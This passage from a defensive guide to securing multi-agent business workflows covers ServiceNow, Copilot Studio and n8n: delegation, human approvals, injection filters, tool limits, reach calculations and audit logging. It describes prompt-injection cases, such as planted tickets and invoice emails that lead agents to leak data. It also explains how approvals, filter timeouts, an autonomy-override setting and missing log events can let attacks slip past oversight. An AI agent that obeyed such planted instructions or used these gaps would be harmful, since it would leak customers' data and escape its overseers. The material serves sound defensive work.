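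The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. *AI Identity*, an April review by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), mentions a NIST concept paper with five focus areas but no instructions for implementing them, and an agent standards initiative that began in February. The review found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations.

A token's contents are fixed once it is issued, so some researchers prefer to record the delegation chain elsewhere. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep a live map of delegations and check it for every request. Someone could then withdraw a permission, or restrict it to the company's network, without replacing any tokens. This should work well within one company, but separate companies would have to share the map or trust the results of each other's checks.

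### What builders can use today

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no built-in way to narrow authority when one agent delegates to another, and MCP does not require it. A programmer can add this with an authorization server that supports token exchange, such as Duende's IdentityServer. This is realistic for a company that controls all the services in the chain.

Among the visual platforms, ServiceNow's role masking comes closest to narrowing authority at each delegation. It limits an agent to a fixed list of roles, but the list doesn't shrink to fit the task, so an agent that may update assets can update all of them whenever its user can. The credential settings in Copilot Studio and n8n determine whose account a step uses, not how much of a caller's authority passes to the next agent. Builders should assume that ServiceNow, Copilot Studio, n8n and Zapier don't narrow authority between agents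 unless the vendor can demonstrate it.

Many companies cannot yet narrow authority between agents because their agents share API keys, and agents that share a key all have the same authority. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. Giving each agent a separate service account with only the permissions it needs is a crude substitute for narrowing tokens, but it works in any tool that can store more than one credential.

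To test whether authority grows at a hand-off, a builder can log in as a user with few rights and ask the first agent for something harmless that only the second agent's account can do, such as updating a test record. If the update succeeds, the chain has given that user a right she did not have.

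## Approvals, content filters and limits on tools

The help desk's mail agent must be able to send mail, so a planted instruction can still misuse it even if its authority is narrow. Workflow tools offer three controls when an agent acts. A person can approve or refuse the action, a filter can look for signs of an attack, or a limit on the tool can rule the action out. Approvals depend on the person paying attention, while filters need a model to recognize the attack. A limit avoids both problems, but it also blocks legitimate requests for the same action.

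### Supervised and autonomous tools in ServiceNow

Builders in ServiceNow set each tool to run either autonomously, as soon as the agent calls it, or under supervision, after a person approves. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* suggests supervision for sensitive or critical actions. AppOmni recommends it for every privileged tool, including those that change records or send email. In AppOmni's planted-ticket test, the administrator had asked only for a summary of one ticket. With supervision, ServiceNow would have asked her to approve copying another ticket's text into the ticket being summarized, and she might have questioned the request.

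One system property can cancel this protection. According to AppOmni, if `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` is "true", an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. ServiceNow describes a broader effect, saying the whole workflow runs autonomously whatever its tools' settings. Both say the default is "false". A reviewer should check this property before looking at individual tools, because a tool set to "Supervised" may still run autonomously if someone has changed the property to "true".

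A supervised agent also needs a person to consult. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* explains that when a fixed flow starts the agent, the builder names a "support user" to review its work. The flow has its own setting for supervised or autonomous mode, so the reviewer has to check that too.

### Approval steps in n8n and Copilot Studio

In n8n, a builder can require approval for a tool by connecting it to a human review step. When the agent calls the tool, the workflow pauses and n8n sends an approval request through Slack, Teams, Gmail or another channel. According to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, an approved tool runs with the values the model supplied, and the agent is notified if the request is refused. The review step also works for tools used by an agent that is itself another agent's tool.

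In n8n, the person who approves an agent's action doesn't have to be the person talking to the agent. This matters for a public chatbot, because a stranger who has persuaded it to export customer records will also approve the export.

Microsoft has announced a similar switch for individual tools in Copilot Studio. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a request that a person can approve once, approve for the session or deny. The request appears in the channel where the agent runs, which suits agents for employees better than public agents. The entry gave September 2026 as the release date but still listed the feature as "in development", so builders may need to check whether they have it.

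For an agent that starts from an email, a preview feature from Microsoft (2025) may fit better. It sends reviewers an Outlook form, waits for a reply and passes the submitted values to the agent. If several people receive the form, the feature uses the first response, so one hasty reply can decide the outcome before the other reviewers have read the form.

Some controls sound like human approval but cover less:

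- Copilot Studio has "AI approvals", in which Microsoft lets a model approve or reject requests under the company's rules. Planted text that reaches this model might persuade it too, so a builder who wants a person's judgement has to add a human step.
- Microsoft's SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, has a "review mode". It asks before it changes Azure infrastructure, but Microsoft notes that emails and Teams posts go out without review.
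- Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, describes a team whose approval card appears in Teams although no workflow is waiting for the answer.

A builder can test for the last problem by leaving a request unanswered and seeing whether the action happens anyway.

### What the approver has to see

Suppose the planted ticket about a late parcel has fooled the intake agent, and the mail agent now asks for permission to "send the customer the order details needed for verification". This sounds routine, and the model may have been misled into describing it that way. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, advises showing the approver the arguments of the call, not the model's story about it. For this email, a useful request would look more like this:

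| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Send an email |
| Target | An outside address that appears in no customer record |
| Data | The full order history of customer 4471 |
| Where the request came from | A ticket from the email address of customer 3920, who has not logged in |

An approver can detect the attack from the mismatch between the two customers, but only if the request includes both the data and the origin. Ordinary software should fill in the origin from the trigger's record, since the model could get it wrong.

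n8n's ready-made variable for these messages contains the tool's name and the values the model wants to use, but not the origin, so the builder has to add that herself. The name is whatever she called the step on the canvas, and "Gmail2" won't help anyone decide.

Copilot Studio's review emails for agents that operate a computer have a "requested by" field, but Microsoft fills it with the name of the builder who owns the connection. A reviewer could easily mistake a stranger's request for a colleague's. The email links to the agent's activity, which the reviewer should open before answering.

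### How well people catch bad requests

Most of the evidence on this question is weak. *HITL Approval Patterns for AI Agent Tool Calls* (Ganglani, 2026) reports results from a browser game by Scale X in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands. Players made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file. They missed 33.4% of commands that leaked data or ran hostile code, and 35.0% of those that misused credentials or went beyond the task.

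The players were right 66.3% of the time. Their errors included harmless commands they blocked as well as threats they approved, so the figure does not mean that they missed about a third of the threats, as Ganglani interprets it. About a third of all the commands were threats, so a player who approved everything would have scored roughly 67%. Since the players caught most threats, they must also have blocked around a third of the harmless commands. In a company, refusals at that rate would soon lead people to ask for the approval step to be dropped.

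Business approvers may do better than these players because they know their customers and an email is easier to read than a shell command. They may also do worse, because the players expected attacks. If a help desk sends an approver 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, she will see a malicious one about every ten weeks. Ganglani expects people in that position to learn that "approve" is almost always right. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it seems very unlikely that anyone could read the ten-thousandth request as carefully as the first.

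Approval fatigue would probably lead people to answer within a second or two, leave long messages unopened, and routinely choose "approve for the session". A low refusal rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most requests are fine. A better check is to occasionally insert a harmless request that approvers should refuse, such as an email to a test address outside the company, and count how many they stop.

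The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Holloran suggests basing the requirement on how much damage an action could do instead of which tool it uses, so a €5 refund might go through while a €500 refund waits for approval. Ganglani recommends limiting each approval in both scope and time. "Approve for the session" limits the time but not the scope, so a person who approves one ordinary reply may also be approving a later message to an address she never saw.

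Holloran also distinguishes approval from authorization. An intern who answers the Slack message may have no right to release a customer's order history, and clicking "approve" should not give them that right.

### How injection filters work

An injection filter is usually another model that reads text on its way to or from the agent's model and estimates how likely that text is to contain an attack. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* describes a filter trained on known techniques, including role playing, paraphrasing, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software logs the text or blocks the response.

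Lowering a content filter's detection threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. In ServiceNow, "Low" flags even slight signs of manipulation, while "High" flags only near-certain attempts. "High" therefore lets the most through, although its name suggests the strictest filtering.

Detection also doesn't always lead to blocking. ServiceNow's overview says the filter logs attempts by default. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, updated the same day in March 2026, says the filter blocks and logs by default, except for platform skills and a customer's own skills, which need manual configuration. In July 2025, ServiceNow presented blocking as an option. AppOmni's attack succeeded with the filter on, but AppOmni doesn't say whether the filter was set to block, so it may have detected the attack and only logged it. The filter's check on MCP tools has a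 separate switch that is off by default.

### What Microsoft's filters inspect

Copilot Studio's built-in protection checks for common prompt injection attempts and departures from the agent's goal, both in the user's messages and in material the agent reads from elsewhere. Microsoft made the checks on outside material generally available in May 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

A company can add a second check by Microsoft Defender, another security product or its own program. Before each tool call, Microsoft sends this checker the recent conversation, the results of earlier steps, the identities of the agent and user, and the trigger. It also sends the proposed tool and inputs and the agent's reasons for choosing them, so the checker can evaluate the action as well as the text. If Defender blocks the call, the user gets a notice and administrators get an alert, according to Microsoft's *Protect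 your environment in real-time during agent runtime*.

Microsoft (2026) gives three examples of attacks that Defender stops:

- An email to an invoice mailbox tells a finance agent to search its files for unrelated secrets and send them to the attacker. Defender blocks the search.
- An employee hides instructions in a SharePoint document. The agent opens a file that the employee may not read and tries to email it to an outside address. Defender blocks the email.
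- A stranger questions a public chatbot to find out what tools and data it has. Defender blocks the tool calls that follow from the probing.

These are Microsoft's own scenarios, and they show what the check is for, not how often it works.

If the checker doesn't respond within one second, Copilot Studio lets the tool run by default. Administrators can choose "Block the query" instead, though a note in the same documentation states without qualification that the tool runs after a second. A company that relies on the stricter setting should test it with a checker that never responds. Agents that use Copilot Studio's older, "classic" orchestration skip the check.

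GitLab makes the opposite choice for its coding agents. According to its *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if the service that looks up the agent's rules keeps failing. This stops work during a fault, which would annoy users of a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours but is reasonable for an agent that can pay invoices.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Neither Microsoft nor ServiceNow gives a rate of missed attacks or false alarms in its descriptions of these filters, though ServiceNow says its filter may miss some attempts. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, from the security company Adversa AI, says that in independent research Copilot Studio's filters and data policies detected leaks but didn't block them. A builder can't tell from this what share of attacks would succeed.

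Even a good filter would not fully protect an inbox that anyone can write to. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer. Filters also block legitimate messages. At a help desk that receives 1,000 genuine tickets a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would block ten of them.

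A company can measure false alarms by running the filter in logging mode on its normal mail. ServiceNow recommends reviewing the logs for a while before turning on blocking. Missed attacks are harder to measure, because the company has to write its own test attacks and will think of fewer than attackers do.

### Limits on connectors, actions and web requests

Administrators of Copilot Studio can restrict an agent's tools with rules that don't depend on interpreting messages. A data policy can block a connector, such as the one for Outlook, throughout an environment. An advanced connector policy lists the connectors that a group of environments may use. Connector action control can disable a single action, so an agent could read a mailbox but not send from it. Copilot Studio adds MCP servers as connectors, so the same policies apply to them.

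Raw web requests deserve a stricter rule because an HTTP Request action can call any address its builder enters and bypasses the identity checks and other controls that connectors provide. If planted text can influence the address or the contents of the request, an attacker could use the action to send data out. Microsoft advises builders to use its published connectors wherever possible and suggests allowing HTTP requests in development environments but restricting them in production.

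A limit on an agent doesn't necessarily protect the system behind its tools. In Gomez's (2026) Copilot Studio demonstration, three agents shared an MCP server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four, and the finance and inventory agents could use two each. Copilot Studio enforced this split regardless of the models' output, but the server required no login, so anyone who could reach its address could presumably have used all eight tools.

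Since September 2026, builders have also been able to write their own rules with "hooks", a preview feature. A hook runs a workflow whenever a certain event occurs, and a hook on tool calls can change a call's values or refuse the call. In another post, Gomez describes a hook that refuses any email with a recipient outside the company. A hook on tool calls resembles the checking function for workflows written as code, except that the agent continues if the hook's workflow fails or times out. Hooks work only with agents on the GitHub Copilot harness. Microsoft now calls this the Microsoft Copilot harness, according to Moore's *Build apps, workflows, and agents together* (2026).

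ServiceNow also limits repetition. By default, an agent can use the same tool at most seven times in a row, and a loop check aborts new runs after five matching updates to a record within 15 minutes. These limits restrict an agent that keeps repeating actions, but AppOmni's attack needed only one read and one update.

### Why a fixed recipient stops a leak

When a model fills in the recipient of an email, planted text can fill it in too. Microsoft's invoice example shows the difference a fixed recipient makes, assuming that the filter has missed the attack:

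1. The agent reads the attacker's email and follows the hidden instructions.
2. It searches its files and writes a message with what it finds.
3. It calls the mail tool. If the model chooses the recipient, the message goes to the attacker. If the builder has entered the accounts team's address, the model supplies only the subject and text, and the message goes to the accounts team.

A filter has to recognise each new wording of the attacker's email, but no wording can change the fixed recipient address. The accounts team may receive a strange message containing confidential text, which is a far smaller problem and also a useful warning.

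To keep the model from choosing who receives an email, an n8n builder should type the addresses into the recipient, copy and blind copy fields instead of using the `$fromAI()` function, which lets the model supply a value. Microsoft provides ready-made searches for Copilot Studio agents that let a model control their email inputs, and for agents that send email to outside mailboxes.

Allowing any address within the company is more flexible but weaker. It would stop the employee in the SharePoint example from sending the file to an outside domain, but she could still have the agent send it to her work mailbox.

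Replies to customers can't all go to one fixed address. The software can instead take the address from the incoming email, so that planted text cannot redirect the reply to a third party. But the sender may be the attacker. For an invoice confirmation, the builder can therefore also fix the wording and let the agent insert only the invoice number. A reply that needs free text should go to a person for approval or come from an agent that can read only the sender's own records. Restricting the recipient does not stop data from leaving in other ways, such as through a web request or a shared document.

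### Matching the control to the action

n8n's *AI Agent Governance* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible changes, messages to outsiders and actions on regulated data. This is a sensible starting point, but a limit can often replace the approval and leave people with fewer requests to read. Filters can run alongside any of the controls below, provided that nothing important depends on them.

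| Kind of action | Most suitable control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Restrict the agent to the records and connectors it needs | Agents read too often for a person to approve each time, and an approver can't easily judge what a harmless-looking search will lead to |
| Draft a message | Let the agent write, but give it no tool for sending | Nothing leaves until a person sends the draft, although she still has to read it |
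| Change an internal record | Restrict the fields and values; ask for approval if nobody can undo the change | Staff can correct most mistakes later, so approval is worth the delay only for the rest |
| Send a message outside the company | Fix the recipient or the wording; otherwise ask for approval of the full message | Nobody can recall the data once it has left, and a filter may miss the attack |
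| Change someone's access rights | Block the action for agents and have an administrator make the change | Such changes are rare enough to do by hand, and one bad change can give an attacker everything the new role allows |

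## Reviewing a workflow: reach, logs and ownership

A company can choose a sensible control for every action in a workflow and still be wrong about who can set the action off. The help desk's builder may think of the records agent as a tool for employees, although the intake agent can call it whenever an email arrives. A review therefore has to follow the connections from each trigger to everything behind it:

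1. List the triggers and who can cause each one. Include chat channels, schedules and other workflows.
2. List the agents, including those inside called workflows and those the platform can find by itself, as ServiceNow does.
3. List the stored credentials, including keys on the server that no step mentions.
4. Note each step's run-as identity, then look up that account's rights in the target application. The workflow tool usually shows only which login a step uses.
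5. List the permitted calls, meaning the agents and workflows that each agent may start.
6. Compute the reach of each trigger.

Step 3 is easy to do badly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt omits the authority an agent gets from its surroundings, such as files, network routes and tokens. Step 5 has to cover ordinary workflows as well as agents. In an example from *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), an agent works in a sealed-off environment but can start a build pipeline that has production credentials, so it can use the pipeline to do things its own account doesn't permit.

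In n8n, an exported workflow file contains much of this information. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study based on such files, notes that they record steps, settings and connections but not what the models wrote or how outside services replied. A reviewer can therefore use the file to establish what a workflow could do, but needs tests and logs to see what it does.

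n8n suggests keeping the results as a short inventory with each agent's purpose, owner, identity, tools, data and logging. It recommends a new review after a new integration, a wider permission or a change of model or tool. A new caller should be on that list too, because it extends what someone else's trigger can set off without any change to the agent itself.

### Computing reach

Reach is the union of the permissions of every agent that a trigger can call, directly or through others. If called(t) is the set of those agents for trigger t, and perm(a) is the set of actions that agent a may take under its run-as identity, then:

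reach(t) = ⋃ perm(a), over every agent a in called(t)

Each action counts once, even if several agents can take it. To find called(t), a reviewer lists the agents that the trigger starts, adds every agent that those agents may call, and repeats this for the added agents until no new ones appear.

Security researchers use a similar measure called the "blast radius". *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and authorization in agents, mentions approaches that define it as everything a user or program can access in a map of permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts only what a mistake can affect before a new authorization decision is required. By that definition, actions that need a person's approval should be counted separately.

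These help desk figures are invented. The intake agent can read tickets, which is one action. The records agent can read, create and update entries in four other tables (customers, orders, refunds and staff accounts), which makes 3 × 4 = 12 actions. The mail agent can send email to any address, which is one more. All calls between the agents are allowed, and every step uses the builder's credentials. An outside email and an employee's chat both start the intake agent, so each can reach 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 actions.

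The builder then makes five changes, one after another:

| Change | Email reaches | Chat reaches | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 14 | 14 | None |
| The records agent uses the employee's account instead of the builder's | 2 | Up to 14 | Every employee needs an account in the customer database, and emailed requests wait for an employee |
| Emails go to a separate intake agent that cannot call other agents | 1 | Up to 14 | Customers get no automatic reply, and the builder has two intake agents to maintain |
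| The records agent loses access to orders, refunds and staff accounts | 1 | 5 | Employees handle these in other applications |
| The records agent can no longer create customers | 1 | 4 | Employees add new customers by hand |
| The mail agent writes only to colleagues, and only after approval | 1 | 3, plus 1 with approval | Someone has to read each request, and employees write to customers themselves |

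An email can now only make an agent read tickets. The agent still sorts and summarises them, and a fixed step shows the result to the staff. The count leaves out fixed steps because the model cannot choose them, but a reviewer should check them separately. An employee's chat message can make an agent read tickets, read and update the customer table and, if someone approves, send internal mail.

The redesigned workflow is considerably less convenient. When a customer wrote that she had moved house, the old workflow saved the new address and confirmed it automatically. Now an employee has to ask for the update and write the confirmation. At two minutes each, 30 such requests a day add an hour of work. Narrow permissions can also make an agent worse at its job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report on a year of one organisation's internal deployments, in which agents with too little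 access reasoned from incomplete information.

### What the number leaves out

The count is useful for comparing two versions of the same workflow, but it gives every action equal weight. Writing to any address was only one of the 14 actions, but it was the one that let data leave the company. Switching to the employee's account may not lower the chat's count, yet it can greatly reduce the number of records the agent can open. A reviewer should also read the list for dangerous combinations, especially access to private data together with a way to send it out.

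A planted instruction can cause more than one action even when the reach is 1. The ticket stays in the system, and when an employee asks the chat about it the next day, the planted text enters a run that can update customer records. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow worked this way. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) includes such paths by assuming that one agent may influence another if the second reads something the first has written. It treats this as a cautious screen, since a path shows only that influence is possible, whether or not any data flowed.

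A reviewer can do the same by noting who may have written the text that each trigger's agents read. At the redesigned help desk, outsiders write the tickets that employees discuss in the chat, so a planted email could eventually set off the chat's three actions, and also the internal mail if someone approves it.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a stricter rule, under which a chain of agents may take only the actions that every agent in it may take, the intersection of their permissions instead of the union. In the original help desk, the intake agent and the records agent have no action in common, so the rule would allow the chain nothing. The difference between 14 and zero measures how much authority the open calls added. But the rule would also stop the records agent from correcting an address at the intake agent's request, unless the builder gave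 the intake agent that permission too.

### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations as a checklist

An estimate of a workflow's reach is only as accurate as the lists behind it, and builders forget things. The ten common mistakes in Microsoft's February 2026 post are a good checklist of what they forget. The post is written for Copilot Studio and includes ready-made searches for Microsoft's Defender console, but most of the checklist applies to any workflow tool.

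| Misconfiguration | What to check |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent shared with the whole company or large groups | Whether all these people need it |
| 2. No login required | Whether the agent is meant for the public, and who agreed to that |
| 3. Risky web requests | Unencrypted addresses, unusual ports, and services that already have a connector |
| 4. Email that could carry data out | Whether the model can choose the recipient |
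| 5. Dormant agents, actions or connections | When someone last used each one |
| 6. Builder's credentials | Whether the user's account or a service account would work |
| 7. Secrets written into the workflow | Keys and passwords in instructions, settings and code |
| 8. MCP tools | Whether the agent still needs each one |
| 9. No instructions for the orchestrator | Whether they state the task and its limits |
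| 10. No active owner | Whether the owner still works at the company |

Microsoft's searches for dormant agents flag published agents unused for 30 days and drafts unchanged for 30 days. They will also flag an agent used only once a year, such as one that prepares the annual accounts, so a reviewer should ask whether an agent is still needed before deleting it. Microsoft advises limiting an agent's availability first to see what depends on it.

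A stored credential can remain valid after the workflow is gone. Nudge Security, a security company, found that OAuth grants often last long after an employee has stopped using a tool (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*). In 2025, attackers stole tokens that customers had given to Drift's AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies. Whoever retires a workflow should therefore also revoke its tokens in the target applications.

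Secrets end up in workflows when a builder pastes in a key while testing and leaves it there. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can then copy the key, and it isn't replaced regularly as a managed secret would be. Microsoft recommends keeping secrets in Azure Key Vault, a separate store that the workflow reads when it runs. A reviewer who finds a key should have it replaced as well as removed, because exports and older versions may still contain it.

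Microsoft's search for leftover MCP tools lists every agent that has any MCP tool, so someone should check each result to see whether anything is wrong.

An agent without instructions must infer its purpose from its tools and the user's messages, which makes it easier to mislead. Missing instructions are the easiest of the ten problems to fix, but adding them gives little protection against planted text.

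### When the owner leaves

When a builder leaves, finding all of her agents can be hard. Markovic reports that Nudge Security customers with any agents had a median of seven, and more than half had agents on at least two platforms. These customers may not be typical, but a company with agents in both Zapier and Copilot Studio can't rely on one vendor's inventory. Markovic adds that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes jobs within the company, so a review should cover internal moves too.

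Microsoft has several ways to assign a new owner, and they cover different agents:

- In the Microsoft 365 admin center, an administrator can choose a new owner for agents made with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, a simpler tool for making agents, according to Microsoft. For Copilot Studio agents, a program can do this through the Microsoft Power Platform API.
- A rule that Pentyala (2026) describes transfers ownerless agents to the former owner's manager in bulk, but only those made with Agent Builder.
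- For agents with their own Entra identity, the automatic transfer of sponsorship can include an email to cosponsors, according to Microsoft. A company has to set this up. Otherwise, Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns, responsibility passes on silently.

A manager who inherits a dozen agents this way may know nothing about them. It would help to set a deadline for her to either confirm that each agent is still needed or retire it. For retirement, n8n recommends revoking the agent's access, removing its identity and archiving its logs so that investigators can still consult them.

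The right owner for an agent may be someone other than its builder. In an interview quoted in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for its results, while the head of security should be responsible for its limits. This makes sense because the business leader is best placed to know whether the company still needs the agent. The inventory should also name a technical contact, since someone has to know how to stop the agent.

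### What a log needs to trace an action to a person

Suppose a customer's address changes and nobody at the help desk remembers asking for it. The database's log records that the records agent made the change, but not what prompted it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a log records one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent had started the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains that also lose context, because the orchestrator passes on only part of the task and the last agent uses a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

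Comparing times does not reliably show which employee made a request. If two employees use the chat in the same minute and the records agent has a service account, the log may show that the agent read two customers' records and updated one, but either employee could have asked for the update.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary logs can't settle such cases in general, because the same entries are consistent with different accounts of who delegated what. Their general argument is sound, but their worked example doesn't support it, because its two ways of dividing six actions between two delegations are identical. So the software has to label each action with its delegation when the action happens. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs and so has an interest in the subject.

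A session number is not enough, according to Mishra and Sharad. Each agent may start its own session, a retry may start another, and a single number cannot show that one task came out of another. The label therefore has to include the task's parent. For the change of address, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:04:12 |
| What started the run | Chat opened by the employee Marta |
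| Delegation and its parent | D-81-2, created under D-81 |
| Calling agent | Intake agent |
| Acting agent | Records agent |
| Run-as identity | Marta's account |
| Action and target | Update the address of customer 3920 |
| Text the agents had read | Ticket 5512, from an outside sender |
| Approval | Not required |
| Result | Saved |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list for calls between agents. It includes the caller, the called agent, the scopes and the parent task, but not the person who started the workflow. An investigator would have to use the workflow's identifier to find its first record, so that record must name the person or email that started the workflow.

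The field for text matters because a delegation shows whose authority an agent acted under, not whose instructions it followed. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their method attributes an injected action to the delegation under which it ran. In AppOmni's attack, that would have been the administrator's delegation. If the record included the ticket's number, an investigator would at least know to read the ticket.

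A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues point out that if the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can tell afterwards whether an action that needed approval got it. The log should also record failed attempts, because a reviewer needs to distinguish an email that an agent sent straight away from one it sent after a check blocked the first version.

Investigators also have to read the agents' logs together. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes a leak in which one agent writes a file, a second reads protected data and a third sends material to an approved service. Each action looks ordinary in its own log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping these records coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer. If a chain runs from Copilot Studio into n8n,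 both systems orchestrate it, so their operators need to agree on an identifier that both systems will record.

Someone who can edit the log can remove the evidence. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- no protection;
- a log that accepts only additions;
- a log in which each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so that a change breaks the chain;
- a log with digital signatures that outsiders can check.

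In tests, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which users would not notice. A builder who can't add such protection can still send a copy of the log to a system she doesn't have permission to edit.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk, since a log with the full text of every ticket is another copy of the customers' data. Mishra and Sharad's design records only the kind of action (read, write, share or invoke) and the item concerned. With such a log, a company could see which customers' records an agent opened, but not what the agent wrote about them.

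### Events missing from Copilot Studio's audit log

A platform's log may contain less than its documentation suggests. Microsoft lists the events that Copilot Studio sends to its audit log, including changes to an agent's login settings and conversations with users. Microsoft also says that the log omits some channels, records activity only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, and holds an identifier for each conversation instead of its text.

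In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that four of the documented events did not appear at all. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes how they created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. They found no record that anyone had:

- changed the agent's login settings;
- changed the settings for App Insights, a service that can record its conversations;
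- shared it with other users;
- published a new version.

A malicious colleague with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation recording, published the agent and then questioned it anonymously from outside. Neither the changes nor the conversation would have appeared in the logs. Knowles describes this as possible but reports no case of it.

Only part of Microsoft's fix lasted. Microsoft rated the gap "important", and in October 2025 Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. By November, the events for login and App Insights settings, which an investigator of such an attack would need most, had become unreliable again. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, but when Knowles published in March, the two events still appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the fault.

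Another user's test may explain one of them. *Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, February 2026) describes changing an agent's login settings and finding an event recording an update to the agent's icon. If the same thing happened to Datadog, a search for the documented name would have missed the event. Microsoft's documentation calls the App Insights event `BotAppInsightsUpdate`, while Datadog searched for `BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate`, so it is worth searching for both.

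The reply to that forum post gives good advice for any platform, which is to test each administrative action, write down the event that actually appears, and base alerts on that list instead of the documentation.

### How many companies can trace their agents

In October 2026, Zorz reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio published the survey, which covered ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

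The 70% figure would include a company that stopped requiring a signature for one minor decision, so it doesn't show that most companies have dropped approvals. The 49% figure is more informative alongside the 84% of the same respondents who claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data. Many of those who claimed this visibility evidently can't account for each action their agents take.

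Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, and the survey supports its argument for strict limits. The respondents also assessed their own companies. But other surveys point the same way:

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* | 40% of organisations have been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions |
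| SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* | 46% cannot easily produce a full record of one agent's past 30 days |
| Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) | 68% cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's |

The questions differ too much for the numbers to be combined. One likely cause, reported by Pogorelec, is that 53% of engineers log their agents' actions under their own identities or personal tokens. A reviewer can check her own company by picking one recent action and trying to trace it.

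### Tests before release

| Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Send a ticket with a hidden instruction to email a test address | No email, however the instruction is worded |
| Call each agent from a workflow that is not allowed to call it | The platform refuses the call and logs it |
| As an employee with few rights, ask for a change that only the builder's account can make | The application refuses the change |
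| Ask a colleague who did not build the workflow to trace a finished action | She finds the person or email that started it, using only the logs |
| Change a test agent's login setting and search the log a day later | The log contains the change, under a name that the alerts cover |
| Revoke a credential during a run | The agent loses access within the time the company has set |

The test with the hidden instruction has to be repeated many times, because a model may ignore the instruction once and follow it the next time. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a stronger test, the builder bypasses the model and makes the forbidden call herself, using the agent's identity and credential. If the application refuses the call, the refusal doesn't depend on how an attacker words a ticket.

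Teams that use GitHub Actions can automate part of the review. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* presents TaintAWI, a program that traces outside text through a workflow to an agent and onward to the scripts that use the agent's output. It takes 0.054 seconds per workflow on average, so a company can check all its workflows after every change. It also recognises conditions that keep outsiders from starting a workflow, which reduced the number of warnings from 881 to 519. A workflow that produces no warnings may still be unsafe, and the share of flaws TaintAWI misses is unknown because nobody has a complete list of real flaws to test it against.

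The revocation test matters because most companies are slow to contain an agent that acts outside its scope. According to SecureWorld, 32% can automatically detect and contain such an action within minutes, while 55% need hours and manual work.

### Signs of trouble afterwards

About a quarter of Illumio's respondents said that AI had connected to a system without approval, about as many that it had accessed data it shouldn't have, and about as many that it had taken or triggered an unauthorised action. A company can watch for these and for several less obvious signs:

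- Someone removes an agent's login or changes its logging. Datadog recommends alerts for both, and suggests watching for unusually frequent publishing and sharing.
- An agent opens records that have nothing to do with the ticket it is handling.
- A message goes to an outside address that appears in no customer record.
- The platform refuses more calls than usual. A builder may have made a mistake in the settings, or someone may be testing what planted text can do.
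- The customer database shows an action under the agent's account, but the workflow tool has no matching run. Someone may have copied the credential.
- The log goes quiet.

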